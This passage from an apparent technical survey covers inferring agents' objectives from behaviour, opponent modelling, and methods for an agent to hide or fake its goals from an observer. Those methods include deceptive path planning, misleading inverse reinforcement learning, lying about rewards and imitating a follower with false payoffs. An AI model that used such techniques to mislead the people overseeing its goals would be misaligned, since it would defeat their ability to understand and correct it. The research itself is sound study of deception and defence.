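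This relies on the strong assumptions that each demonstrator already responds correctly to the others' actual policies and that none acts to influence the observer. Zhang and colleagues' non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, covered in a later section, makes the observer one of the players.

Some recent methods relax the equilibrium assumption. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for studying social behaviour in psychology and neuroscience, gives each agent a belief about how the others will act. Equilibrium is one of several possible beliefs, as is limited reasoning about others. To simplify the problem, the method also assumes that an agent's reward depends only on the state it reaches.

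Other work assumes a quantal response equilibrium, in which every player responds to the others with softmax noise. This noise makes the objective easier to infer. A perfect player who always steps towards A reveals that A is better but not by how much, whereas a noisy player who does so 80% of the time reveals a value difference of $\ln(0.8/0.2)/\beta\approx1.39/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the softmax's inverse temperature. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) cites an earlier result that observations of a quantal response equilibrium are more informative than those of a Nash equilibrium.

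To convert that difference into a reward, the observer needs to know $\beta$. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates the rewards and the players' rationality together in competitive games. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ would produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't determine the scale of the rewards. The paper's experiments fix the scale by giving the true reward parameters a length of 1. The paper proves that, if the observer knows the transition function, the error in the recovered rewards shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of observations.

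Speed also matters if the observer has to respond during play. Older methods solve an optimisation problem at each step and plan against the single most likely objective. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) instead trains a neural network in advance to sample from the observer's belief about the opponent's objective. The network draws 1,000 possible objectives in about 7 milliseconds. One version of the planner sorts these into two groups and plans for both, so that it doesn't commit to one objective too early.

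### Many objectives explain the same actions

A reward function that is zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell recognised this kind of ambiguity in 2000. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* makes the same point about games, where any set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if all payoffs are constant.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

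$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the state. Over an infinite run the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no policy can affect. For example, with $\gamma=0.9$ an intruder might receive an extra 0.9 for reaching the left door and lose 1 on leaving it a step later. The loss is worth $-0.9$ when discounted, so the total is unchanged, although the reward function now seems to place a value on the door. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* points out that this ambiguity remains even when the model gives every reward function a unique best policy.

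Other ambiguities matter once circumstances change. An intruder who wants the vault behaves exactly like one who wants a painting that hangs in the vault, until someone moves the painting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an observer can resolve such cases by watching optimal behaviour across enough different environments, but a guard can seldom rearrange the building and observe the same intruder again.

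Inferring rewards is harder with several agents. *MA-UITD* cites a 2025 result by Freihaut and Ramponi that rewards in general-sum Markov games (those where the players' interests need not be opposed) can't be uniquely identified from demonstrations without further assumptions. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which the rewards in a competitive Markov game are unique. It describes the rewards with a limited number of parameters and uses the observed equilibrium to derive equations that the parameters must satisfy. If there are too few independent equations to determine the parameters, the method returns the whole set of rewards that fit. A guard could then look for a response that works tolerably well against every objective in that set.

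Armstrong and Mindermann identified a deeper problem when the observer doesn't know how rational the demonstrator is. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The observer sees only $\pi$, and for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. An intruder who walks straight to the vault may want to reach it and plan well, or may want to avoid it and have a planner that reliably picks the worst action.

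In general, if a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ explain an agent's policy, then so does the pair $(-p,-R)$, in which the reward function is negated and the planner minimises where $p$ maximises. Watching the agent in more environments may not distinguish the two explanations, because they can predict the same behaviour in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out the second explanation either. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both signs takes hardly any extra code, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs the observed policy. The argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one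 can design a language that makes any chosen explanation short. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about rationality or rewards that observation alone can't supply. People appear to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

This ambiguity is most serious for an assistant trying to do what a person wants. Without assumptions about the planner, the assistant can't rule out a shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one. The ambiguity matters less to a guard who only wants to predict an intruder's next move, because $(p,R)$ and $(-p,-R)$ predict the same move.

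### When the true objective is not on the list

Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem, mentioned earlier for guaranteeing accurate predictions, also guarantees that play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching policies. The theorem applies when two players meet repeatedly, each gives some positive probability to the other's actual policy (game theorists say such beliefs contain a "grain of truth"), and each always plays the best response to its current belief.

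The condition is hard to meet when both players are learning. The opponent's policy is then a best response to a belief, so each player's list has to include policies that reason about a similar list. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) illustrate this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player's list contains only policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any belief over this list is also on the list, so the theorem applies. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response may no longer be on the list.

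Nachbar and others proved that this difficulty is unavoidable in many games. According to Albrecht and colleagues' summary of these results, under certain conditions, players with beliefs about each other's behaviour can't predict correctly while also playing optimally given those beliefs.

Leike and colleagues got around the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that tells an agent whether a given program will output 1 with probability greater than some number $p$, even if that program also consults the oracle. This could lead to a paradox, because a program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering such queries at random, so the program outputs each digit half the time and both answers are equally good.

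Using reflective oracles, Leike and colleagues built a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs over the class. Reflective oracles can't be computed exactly. An algorithm can approximate one more and more closely, but there is no way to compute how close it is at any given step.

The result must be modified if the agents don't know how their environment works. An agent that plays optimally given its beliefs may avoid an action it wrongly thinks is disastrous, and so never discover the mistake. To keep agents exploring, Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its belief and acts as if it were true. If every agent does this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach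 to any computable game.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that convergence doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Two such agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may end up defecting forever. The paper also calls the solution purely theoretical, so it doesn't directly help a guard who has a short list of possible objectives and one night to act.

The lists of opponent types used in practice are usually much narrower. Gallego and colleagues criticise standard type-based methods because none of the listed types reasons about the observer. Zhu and Lin's planners assume that each opponent is heading for a fixed cell, with occasional random moves. On an 8×8 grid with one opponent, Zhu and Lin compared a planner that kept its initial belief with one that updated its belief and replanned after every move. They scored each planner by the average number of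 steps it took to reach its destination, counting a collision as 32 steps.

Updating reduced the average from 6.62 to 4.76 against opponents that mostly headed for their own destinations. It made almost no difference (5.00 against 4.96) when the opponents sometimes chased the planner. A chaser has no fixed destination, so the true type wasn't on the list.

On a 12×12 grid with four agents, a planner that searched ahead using its beliefs averaged 8.26 steps against the first kind of opponent. A simple rule that avoided moves that risked a collision and went around stopped opponents averaged 8.44. Against chasers, the rule averaged fewer steps than the planner, 11.76 compared with 13.65. Scores varied widely between runs, so the small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than the other.

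A wrong list of possible opponent types isn't always a problem. Albrecht and colleagues proved that an agent can still complete its task with a form of optimality if the process it expects under the wrong types matches the real one in a precise, step-by-step sense. Designers can check for this match in practice.

### When the opponent acts for the observer's eyes

An opponent can also mislead an observer whose list is complete. In the yard example, suppose the intruder wants B but takes its first three steps towards A. The guard's belief in A rises to 0.95, as before. Each step back towards B multiplies the odds on A by $0.2/0.7$, so the guard still favours A after two such steps and stops favouring it only on the third. An intruder who knows the guard's method can plan a route that exploits this delay, as the next section describes.

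The guard's mistake was to assume that an intruder who wants B would step towards A only 30% of the time. It could add a third type, an intruder who wants B but imitates one who wants A. If the guard gives A a prior of one half, and splits the other half equally between honest and imitating B-seekers, three steps towards A raise its belief in A to only 0.66:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8^3}{0.5\times0.8^3+0.25\times0.3^3+0.25\times0.8^3}\approx0.66.$$

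Further steps can rule out the honest B-seeker but can't distinguish A from the imitator. The belief in A therefore approaches two thirds, which is A's share of the two types' combined prior probability. The guard also has no obvious way to estimate the share of imitators, since intruders will imitate more often if it works.

### What neural opponent models predict

In larger games, designers often can't list the opponent's possible types or calculate how each would act, so they train a neural network on recorded games instead. The network turns the history of play into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the agent's policy receives along with its ordinary observations. The training target determines what the embedding contains. Some methods train the network to predict the opponent's next action, and others train it to predict a future state of the game.

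Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested which prediction target works best. Their system, MIX, has four networks, each of which takes in the agent's current observation and previous action and keeps a memory of earlier ones. During training, one network learns to predict the opponents' actions, another their current observations, a third the state of the game one or two steps ahead, and the fourth the agent's own total reward over the next few steps. A further component learns how much weight to give each network's embedding. MIX needs the opponents' observations and actions during training but not during play.

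They used four games and between 5 and 20 training runs per setting:

- Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with three cards
- a predator-prey game in which the prey sees only nearby predators
- a foraging game in which two agents compete for food but must cooperate to collect some of it
- a football game with six opponents

The best target depended on the game, and each of the four did badly in at least one. Predicting the agent's own future reward worked best in the predator-prey and foraging games but poorly in Kuhn poker. Predicting the opponent's observations or the future state worked better there, probably because the opponent's observation in poker includes its hidden card. Predicting the opponents' actions generally worked poorly, except in football. MIX matched or beat all four targets in every game except Kuhn poker, where it did slightly worse than the network trained to predict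 the opponent's observations.

A poorly chosen opponent model can be worse than none. OMG, an earlier method that represents the opponent's intent as a future state, did worse than an agent with no opponent model in one version of the predator-prey game. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reconstructing a state that the prey can only partly see.

A simple classifier, trained on embeddings from 1,600 games and tested on 400 others, identified the agent's opponent well above chance, even from the embedding trained only on the agent's own rewards. But identifying one of a few familiar opponents is easier than working out what an opponent wants. The embedding that improves play most may show how much the opponent will reduce the agent's reward without revealing the opponent's objective.

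### When modelling pays

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, trained a network whose output is easier to interpret. Two agents compete for food on an 11×11 grid and see only cells within a radius of 2 or 5. The network takes the current observation, up to 50 earlier ones, and the changes between them, which show when an opponent has just disappeared from view. It outputs a heatmap giving the probability that the opponent is heading for each cell.

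To train the network, Petran and Edelkamp labelled each moment of finished games with the place where the opponent next found food, or where it ended up if it found none. They first trained it on games between simple programmed players, because an agent given a useless heatmap early on learns to ignore it permanently. The agent then learned to play against a "greedy" opponent that goes for the nearest food. They compared it with an otherwise similar agent without the heatmap, using three training runs per setting and 1,000 test games per run.

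The table covers a map with seven scattered food items, in settings where training went well. It shows how many more items per game, on average, the agent with the heatmap collected than the agent without one. For the last column, Petran and Edelkamp replaced the trained agent's heatmap with zeros during the test.

| Opponent | Vision radius | Advantage | Advantage with heatmap zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
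| Greedy, used in training | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy, used in training | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Goes for random food, new to the agent | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Goes for random food, new to the agent | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracks the agent to block it | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracks the agent to block it | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The model helped against opponents that sought food but made little difference against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a food-seeker's movements reveal something the agent doesn't know, whereas a tracker's target is the agent itself, which already knows where it is. The model also helped little on a second map where food was plentiful, because an agent that lost one item could quickly find another.

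Some of the benefit was separate from inference during play, apparently because the opponent model made training more stable. When the agent learned from one step of reward at a time, the version without the heatmap often trained badly, while the version with it never collapsed and, on the map with scattered food, kept an advantage of 0.28 to 0.92 items even with the heatmap set to zero.

A simpler aid could sometimes replace the model. When both agents received a map of where they had last seen food and the opponent, the model's average advantage against the greedy opponent fell from 0.96 items to 0.04 at the larger vision radius, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 at the smaller one. These averages include the settings where training was unstable.

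Each setting had only three training runs, and for the tracker at radius 2 the variation between runs was larger than the measured advantage. Zeroing the heatmap gives the agent an input unlike anything in its training, so the drop in performance may overstate how much it relied on the prediction. The comparison agent also had no access to the history that the heatmap summarises, so some of the advantage may come from memory rather than from inferring goals.

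The opponents in both sets of experiments followed policies that didn't adapt to the model, so the results don't show how well it would perform against an opponent trying to deceive it. Petran and Edelkamp's labels would still be correct for an opponent that feints and then reaches its food, because the labels record where the opponent finally went. But the network could only learn to recognise the kinds of feint that appeared in its training games.

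## Hiding or faking an objective from an observer with a fixed method of inference

If an observer always infers objectives in the same way, an opponent that knows the method can work out what the observer will believe after any sequence of actions, and choose the sequence that produces the belief most useful to the opponent. None of the observers in this section suspects that someone is trying to mislead it. Later sections deal with observers that do, and with victims that learn from experience.

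### Planning around the observer's belief

A guard expects 90% of intruders targeting the vault to use the left door, compared with 30% of those targeting the archive. The guard initially considers the two targets equally likely, sees which door the intruder uses, and then locks the room that seems the more likely target. An intruder who knows all this can work out the following table in advance.

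| Door | Guard's belief in "vault" | Room locked | Return if after the vault | Return if after the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.75 | Vault | 0 | 0.81 |
| Right | 0.125 | Archive | 0.81 | 0 |

Every intruder therefore goes to the door further from the room it wants, so the guard locks the wrong room every time and loses 0.81 a night. A guard who ignored the doors and tossed a coin would lose at most 0.45, so using a fixed method of inference can be worse than using none.

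Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. They replace the agent's reward $R(s,a)$ with a belief-induced reward $L(s,B,a)$, which also depends on the observer's belief $B$. A rule $f$ gives the probability of each next belief. The agent then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}L(s_t,B_t,a_t)\right],\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t),\quad B_{t+1}\sim f(\cdot\mid s_t,B_t,a_t).$$

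This is an ordinary MDP whose states are pairs $(s,B)$. The observer makes no choices, so the agent can treat the observer's belief as part of the environment and plan with standard methods. The new belief must depend only on the old belief and the latest step. Ornik and Topcu also keep the set of possible beliefs finite, because otherwise the MDP would have infinitely many states.

In the main example, robbers on a grid want to reach one of three banks, and the police hold a single guess about which one. After each move, the police keep their guess with probability 0.9. Otherwise, they choose the bank where the robbers are standing or, if the robbers are not at a bank, choose at random among the banks the robbers just moved closer to. At their target bank, the robbers get 10 per step while the guess is wrong and −10 per step while it is right.

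Robbers who take the shortest path and stay at the bank average −10 per step, because the police eventually guess correctly. The optimal policy averages about 3.9. In one run, the robbers reached their bank after eight steps and stayed until the police guessed correctly. They then walked towards another bank until the police changed their guess, after which the robbers returned to their bank and repeated the process.

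The trick keeps working because these police have no memory, as Ornik and Topcu acknowledge. The 3.9 shows that the planning method works, but it is little guide to how easily the robbers could fool a better observer.

The robbers also need a usable decoy. Their reward fell greatly when both of the other banks were off limits, but barely changed when only one was, since they could feint towards the other.

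The deceiver may not know everything about its victim. Ornik and Topcu consider three gaps:

- If the robbers can't see the current guess, they need a belief about the police's belief, and the problem becomes a POMDP. An approximate solution earned less than the fully informed policy but much more than the direct path.
- If they know only that the police reconsider with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 per step, they can plan for the worst case. This earned about 3.5 per step.
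- If they know only that the reward for fooling the police is between 1 and 20, planning for the worst case again earned about 3.5.

The last two gaps do little harm because the best plan is much the same in every case. Confident mistakes can do more harm. Robbers who planned for a probability of 0.1 lost a good deal when the true value differed by more than 0.1.

Ornik and Topcu count any use of knowledge about the observer's beliefs as deception, whether or not the observer comes to believe something false. Their framework therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that hides its goal from one that pretends to have a different goal. The reward function $L$ determines which of the two strategies yields more reward.

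### Uncertainty or a decoy

Writers on deception often call hiding the truth dissimulation and displaying something false simulation. An intruder who walks down the middle of the yard is dissimulating, and one who walks towards the wrong room is simulating. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) built a planner that can do either, and they call dissimulation ambiguity and simulation exaggeration.

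Their observer uses Bayes' rule and the softmax model of whole paths described earlier. The parameter $\alpha=1/\beta$ measures how much inefficiency the observer expects. All costs are measured in units of $\alpha$ to simplify the formulas. $V_G(s)$ is the softmax value of heading for goal $G$ from state $s$, which is roughly the negative of the remaining cost.

The cost already paid is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the observer updates its belief. What remains is

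$$P(G\mid s)\approx\frac{P(G)\,e^{V_G(s)-V_G(s_1)}}{\sum_{G'}P(G')\,e^{V_{G'}(s)-V_{G'}(s_1)}},$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state and $P(G)$ is the observer's prior. The approximation is good when chance has little effect on the agent's movements.

For example, suppose an agent starts ten steps from both A and B, and each step costs 0.5. At a cell eight steps from A and twelve from B, the odds on A are about $e^{1-(-1)}\approx7.4$, so the observer's belief in A is 0.88. The observer would have the same belief if the agent had first gone right up to B and then walked to this cell, because the detour adds the same cost under both goals. The planner can therefore calculate the observer's belief at every cell in advance, without adding it to the state.

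The agent must reach its true goal $G^*$ with the highest probability possible. Among the policies that do so, it picks the one that minimises the expected total of a deception cost $f$ along the way. For exaggeration, the cost at each state is

$$f=1+P(G^*\mid s)-\max_{G\neq G^*}P(G\mid s),$$

and for ambiguity it is

$$f=\sum_{G}\sum_{G'}\big|P(G\mid s)-P(G'\mid s)\big|.$$

With one true goal and one decoy, these give the following costs.

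| Observer's belief in the true goal | Exaggeration cost | Ambiguity cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

An agent that wants ambiguity tries to keep the observer from becoming confident about its objective, whether rightly or wrongly, while an agent that exaggerates tries to make the observer confident in the wrong objective.

The planner is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its variables are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. Solvers can find the best policy overall, not just one that small changes can't improve. A second linear program then chooses the quickest of the equally deceptive policies, since the agent could otherwise linger without penalty wherever the deception cost is zero. Savas and colleagues also multiply the cost at each state by $\gamma_a^{T_{\min}(s)}$,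 where $T_{\min}(s)$ is the fewest steps needed to reach that state. Lowering $\gamma_a$ reduces the cost at distant states, which encourages longer detours.

How far the agent detours also depends on how efficient the observer expects it to be. If the observer expects near-perfect efficiency, the agent can mislead it just by avoiding the cells on shortest paths to the true goal. If the observer expects more mistakes, the agent has to go closer to the decoy, and with $\alpha=6$ and $\gamma_a=0.8$ it went to the decoy before the true goal. Above about $\alpha=20$ the agent took the shortest path, because an observer that expects almost random movement can't learn anything from a path and so can't be misled by one.

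Time limits also restrict deception. On a map of Manhattan with real traffic data, Savas and colleagues required the agent to reach its destination on time with probability 0.8. The agent drove straight there when it had 30 minutes, but when it had 40, it crossed to the other side of the road network and feinted towards a decoy.

In a test of whether such paths fool people, 320 participants recruited online each saw the first part of one path and guessed its goal. The linear-programming paths produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path and twice as often as paths from an earlier method by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, which improves a path by small local changes.

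Masters and Sardina had proposed the simpler rule of visiting the decoy nearest the true goal first. It also fooled people in this study but failed in a second one, with 240 participants and four possible goals, because its path there was the shortest path. The new paths misled significantly more people than that path did. They did not produce significantly more wrong first guesses than the local-change method, but when participants also named a second choice, they more often missed the true goal with both guesses on the new paths.

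The participants weren't using the planner's formula, so a deceiver may need only a rough model of its observer. However, each person saw part of a single path and couldn't learn from mistakes. The studies also tested only exaggeration, which Dragan and colleagues had already found more deceptive than ambiguity.

### Three ways to mislead inverse reinforcement learning

In *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025) designed policies to mislead an observer that uses inverse reinforcement learning. The inference methods they consider all start from averages over the agent's recorded behaviour. An agent can change those averages, and therefore the rewards the observer infers, by changing how often it visits each state and takes each action.

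Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's total reward is $\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$. Let $x^*$ maximise this total, subject to the rules of the environment and a minimum number of visits to the agent's goal states. Kim and colleagues keep those constraints and add a term to the objective, with a weight $w>0$ that sets the importance of deception.

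Diversionary deception aims for any wrong conclusion. It rewards the agent for behaving differently from $x^*$:

$$\max_x\;\sum_{s,a}\Big[r(s,a)\,x(s,a)+w\big(x(s,a)-x^*(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

Targeted deception aims for one particular wrong conclusion. The designer chooses a pattern of visits $x_{\text{tar}}$ that would suit the false goal, and penalises departures from it:

$$\max_x\;\sum_{s,a}\Big[r(s,a)\,x(s,a)-w\big(x(s,a)-x_{\text{tar}}(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

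Equivocal deception aims to make a real and a false goal equally plausible. It penalises any difference between the total visits to each:

$$\max_x\;\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,x(s,a)-w\Big(\sum_{s\in S_{\text{goal}}}\sum_a x(s,a)-\sum_{s\in S_{\text{decoy}}}\sum_a x(s,a)\Big)^2.$$

Targeted deception is a form of simulation, while equivocal deception is closer to dissimulation. A diversionary policy moves away from the behaviour that would reveal the truth, without steering the observer towards any particular alternative belief. Solvers handle the targeted and equivocal problems efficiently because their objectives are concave, so any local maximum is also global. The diversionary objective is convex and may have many local maxima that are not global.

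A short argument limits the cost of deception. In the diversionary case, let $x_d$ be the solution, $R_d$ its ordinary reward and $R^*$ the reward of $x^*$. The agent could have chosen $x^*$, for which the added term is zero, so $x_d$ must score at least $R^*$ on the new objective. Therefore

$$R^*-R_d\;\le\;w\sum_{s,a}\big(x_d(s,a)-x^*(s,a)\big)^2.$$

The squared differences are bounded, so the largest possible loss grows in proportion to $w$. Similar arguments apply to the targeted and equivocal cases. A designer can calculate a weight from the largest acceptable loss.

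Kim and colleagues tested all three in a simulated network of five machines, some of which do real work while the others are decoys. Each machine can be normal, targeted, exploited or breached, and at every step it waits, defends or resets. The attacker watches, infers rewards and attacks the machine that looks most valuable. The table gives results for two versions of each test, with different mixtures of real machines and decoys. The last column gives results against an attacker that uses a neural network to infer rewards.

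| Form of deception | Weight $w$ | Share of best reward kept | Attacks on a real machine, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 98.04%, 99.07% | 0, 0 |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 99.95%, 99.90% | 0, 0 |
| Equivocal | 50 | 99.99%, 99.98% | 36, 34 |

Without deception, the attacker found a real machine in at least 99% of runs. Under targeted deception, it always attacked a decoy the designers had chosen. The policies also misled two older methods of inverse reinforcement learning, though with more fluctuation in the equivocal case, so the defender didn't need to know exactly which method the attacker used.

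Deception probably loses so little reward partly because decoys yield only 1% as much as real machines, so making them behave oddly sacrifices almost nothing. An agent that has to deceive the observer through its own valuable actions may lose much more.

Increasing the weight does not always improve deception either. In the diversionary test with one real machine, the attacker found it every time at weights up to 0.3, never at 0.4, and in 42 runs out of 100 at 0.9. Random guessing among the five machines would have found it in 20. In an equivocal test with one real machine and two chosen decoys, a weight of 500 reduced attacks on the real machine to 6 in 100, so attacks were no longer spread evenly across the three.

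The guaranteed reward was also much lower than the reward the policy earned. In the diversionary test with two real machines, the guarantee is at least 80% of the best reward only for weights up to about 0.243. At a weight of 0.4, where the attacker never chose a real machine, the guarantee is only about 67%, but the policy kept 99.07%. Kim and colleagues leave the study of observers that expect deception to future work.

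### When the observer can intervene

Savas and colleagues model an observer who only watches, so they treat a misleading path as valuable in itself. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025) let the observer block part of the map, so the observer's false belief helps the agent only if it changes what the observer blocks.

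Suppose an agent's two possible goals, A and B, are both ten steps away. The observer can block the left gate, which adds ten steps to the route to A, or the right gate, which adds ten to the route to B. It blocks the left gate if it assigns goal A a probability above 0.5, and the right gate otherwise. An agent that wants A therefore gains as much from lowering that probability to 0.49 as from lowering it to 0.01, but Savas and colleagues' exaggeration cost would still reward the agent for lowering it further.

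In general, let $J_i(G)$ be the cost of reaching goal $G$ after intervention $i$. An observer with belief $b$ chooses

$$i^*(b)=\arg\max_i\sum_G b(G)\,J_i(G).$$

Suttle and colleagues offer two objectives. The agent can minimise $J_{i^*(b)}(G^*)$, its own cost after the intervention the observer will choose given its belief. This resembles exaggeration, since the agent benefits from steering the observer towards a harmless intervention. Alternatively, the agent can minimise $\max_i\sum_G b(G)J_i(G)$, the most damage the observer expects it can do. In the gate example this equals $10+10\max(b(A),1-b(A))$, which is lowest when the observer is completely unsure, so this objective resembles ambiguity. Either objective can replace the deception cost in Savas and colleagues' linear program.

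They compared these planners with the earlier ones on two grids where the observer could add a single obstacle. They also included a cautious planner that prepares for the worst obstacle without trying to influence the observer's choice. Each agent followed its plan until the observer added the obstacle and then took the shortest remaining route.

The new planners did best when the intervention came during what Suttle and colleagues call the critical deception window, the period when both the observer's belief and the agent's final cost depend heavily on the agent's position. The window lasted from step 1 to step 5 on one grid and from step 19 to step 30 on the other. On the first grid, the new planners beat the older ones throughout the window and matched or beat the cautious planner. On the second, they generally did better than the older ambiguity planner until step 26 and worse after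 that.

Outside the window, the results were mixed, and the older planners did better on the first grid. They also had a weakness on the second grid, where they sometimes made long detours to mislead the observer about goals that no obstacle could affect. The two small grids illustrate the idea, but they are not enough to establish how often such windows occur in practice.

### Lying about rewards

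In what McMahan and colleagues call an inception attack, a player lies about its reward function before play begins. The attacker knows both players' reward functions. The victim knows its own, $R_1$, but has been told a false version of the attacker's, $R_2^\dagger$.

From $R_2^\dagger$ the victim works out a set $\Pi^b(R_2^\dagger)$ of policies that the attacker might follow, and prepares for the worst of them:

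$$\max_{\pi_1}\;\min_{\pi_2\in\Pi^b(R_2^\dagger)}V_1^{\pi_1,\pi_2}.$$

The victim's set contains only one policy if it trusts completely and every policy if it trusts nothing, and the second case is the secure response discussed in a later section. The attacker knows the set and can work out which policies are optimal for the victim. It then maximises its own payoff against the least favourable of these, and looks for the false reward function that makes this guaranteed payoff largest.

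In their one-step game, described earlier, the attacker claims to prefer R by a small amount $\varepsilon$, whatever the victim does.

| Victim plays | Attacker plays | Victim's payoff | Attacker's true payoff | Attacker's claimed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | L | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| U | R | 1 | 0 | $5+\varepsilon$ |
| D | L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | R | 0 | 0 | $\varepsilon$ |

If the claims were true, R would strictly dominate L, earning the attacker more against either of the victim's actions. A victim that believes the claims therefore plays U, and the attacker gets its payoff of 5 by playing L.

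If the attacker tells the truth, the game has other Nash equilibria besides D against L, which McMahan and colleagues say is the only one, but the attacker gets 0 in all of them. Let $p$ be the probability that the victim plays U, and $q$ the probability that the attacker plays L. If $p$ is above zero, the attacker earns $5p$ from L and 0 from R, so it always plays L. The victim would then do better by never playing U, which is a contradiction. The victim therefore plays D in every equilibrium, and the attacker gets 0 whatever it does. D earns the victim $q$ and U would earn it $1-q$, so D is a best response, and the two strategies form an equilibrium, whenever $q\ge\tfrac12$.

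All these equilibria are worth 0 to the attacker, but they affect what an honest attacker can expect from a cautious victim. If the victim thinks that $q$ could be anything from $\tfrac12$ to 1, its expected payoff is

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q=p+q(1-2p).$$

For any $p$ up to $\tfrac12$, the worst case is $q=\tfrac12$, which gives the victim exactly $\tfrac12$. A larger $p$ guarantees less. The victim may therefore reasonably play U up to half the time, so an honest attacker who plays L would average up to 2.5, although it can guarantee itself only 0. The lie raises that guarantee to 5.

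Finding the best lie is hard in general. There are infinitely many false reward functions, each leads to a different set of expected policies, and for each set the attacker has to solve the victim's problem before its own. McMahan and colleagues make the search manageable by considering only lies that give the attacker a strictly dominant strategy, as in the example. The argument has four steps:

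1. A rational player never uses a strictly dominated strategy, so a victim that believes the lie and thinks the attacker rational expects exactly one policy.
2. Two lies that suggest the same policy have the same effect on the victim. The attacker can therefore search over policies instead of reward functions.
3. A strictly dominant policy never involves randomness, so the number of candidates is finite. In a one-step game the attacker can try each of its actions in turn, find the victim's best responses to it and solve a linear program for its own best reply.
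4. Once the attacker has chosen the policy it wants the victim to expect, it can easily invent rewards to match. For example, it can claim a bonus for every action that follows the policy and nothing for any other action.

Trying every policy in a Markov game with many steps would take too long, so the attacker works backwards from the last step and solves a small game at each state. The whole calculation takes polynomial time.

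The result is the best lie of this kind, but a different kind of lie could do better. Suppose the victim also has a safe action that always pays it 0.6. That action is the best response only if the victim expects the attacker to mix L and R fairly evenly. An attacker who would gain from the safe action cannot induce it by claiming a dominant strategy, because the victim would then expect either L or R with certainty.

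The victim in this model also never revises its belief. Its policy depends on the current state and the time step, not on what the attacker has done so far. If the two played again, a victim that remembered seeing L could conclude that the attacker had lied about preferring R, so to keep up the lie the attacker would have to act as if it did prefer R.

### Imitating another objective

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a policy, and the follower sees it and responds. A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs can learn about them by trying different policies and observing the responses. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, showed that the follower can profit by misleading such a leader, consistently responding as a follower with different payoffs would.

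Suppose a guard announces the probability $c$ of locking the vault and otherwise locks the archive. The guard loses 1 if the intruder gets into either room, while the intruder values the vault at 4 and the archive at 1. An honest intruder tries the vault as long as $4(1-c)\ge c$, or up to $c=0.8$. The guard finds this switching point by trying different values of $c$, then settles there. The intruder keeps trying the vault and gets in 20% of the time, so it gains an average of 0.8 a night and the guard loses 0.2.

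Now suppose the intruder imitates someone who values the vault very slightly more than the archive. It switches rooms when $c$ is just above 0.5, and the guard settles at that value instead. The intruder still tries the vault, but gets in about half the time and averages about 2 a night. The guard loses about 0.5, the same as if it had learned nothing and locked each room half the time.

The imitation lowers the intruder's payoff while the guard is learning. When the guard tries $c=0.6$, the intruder has to target the archive, which earns it 0.6 on average, although the vault would have earned 1.6. But every choice the intruder makes is consistent with the false payoffs, so the guard will never see an action that shows they are false.

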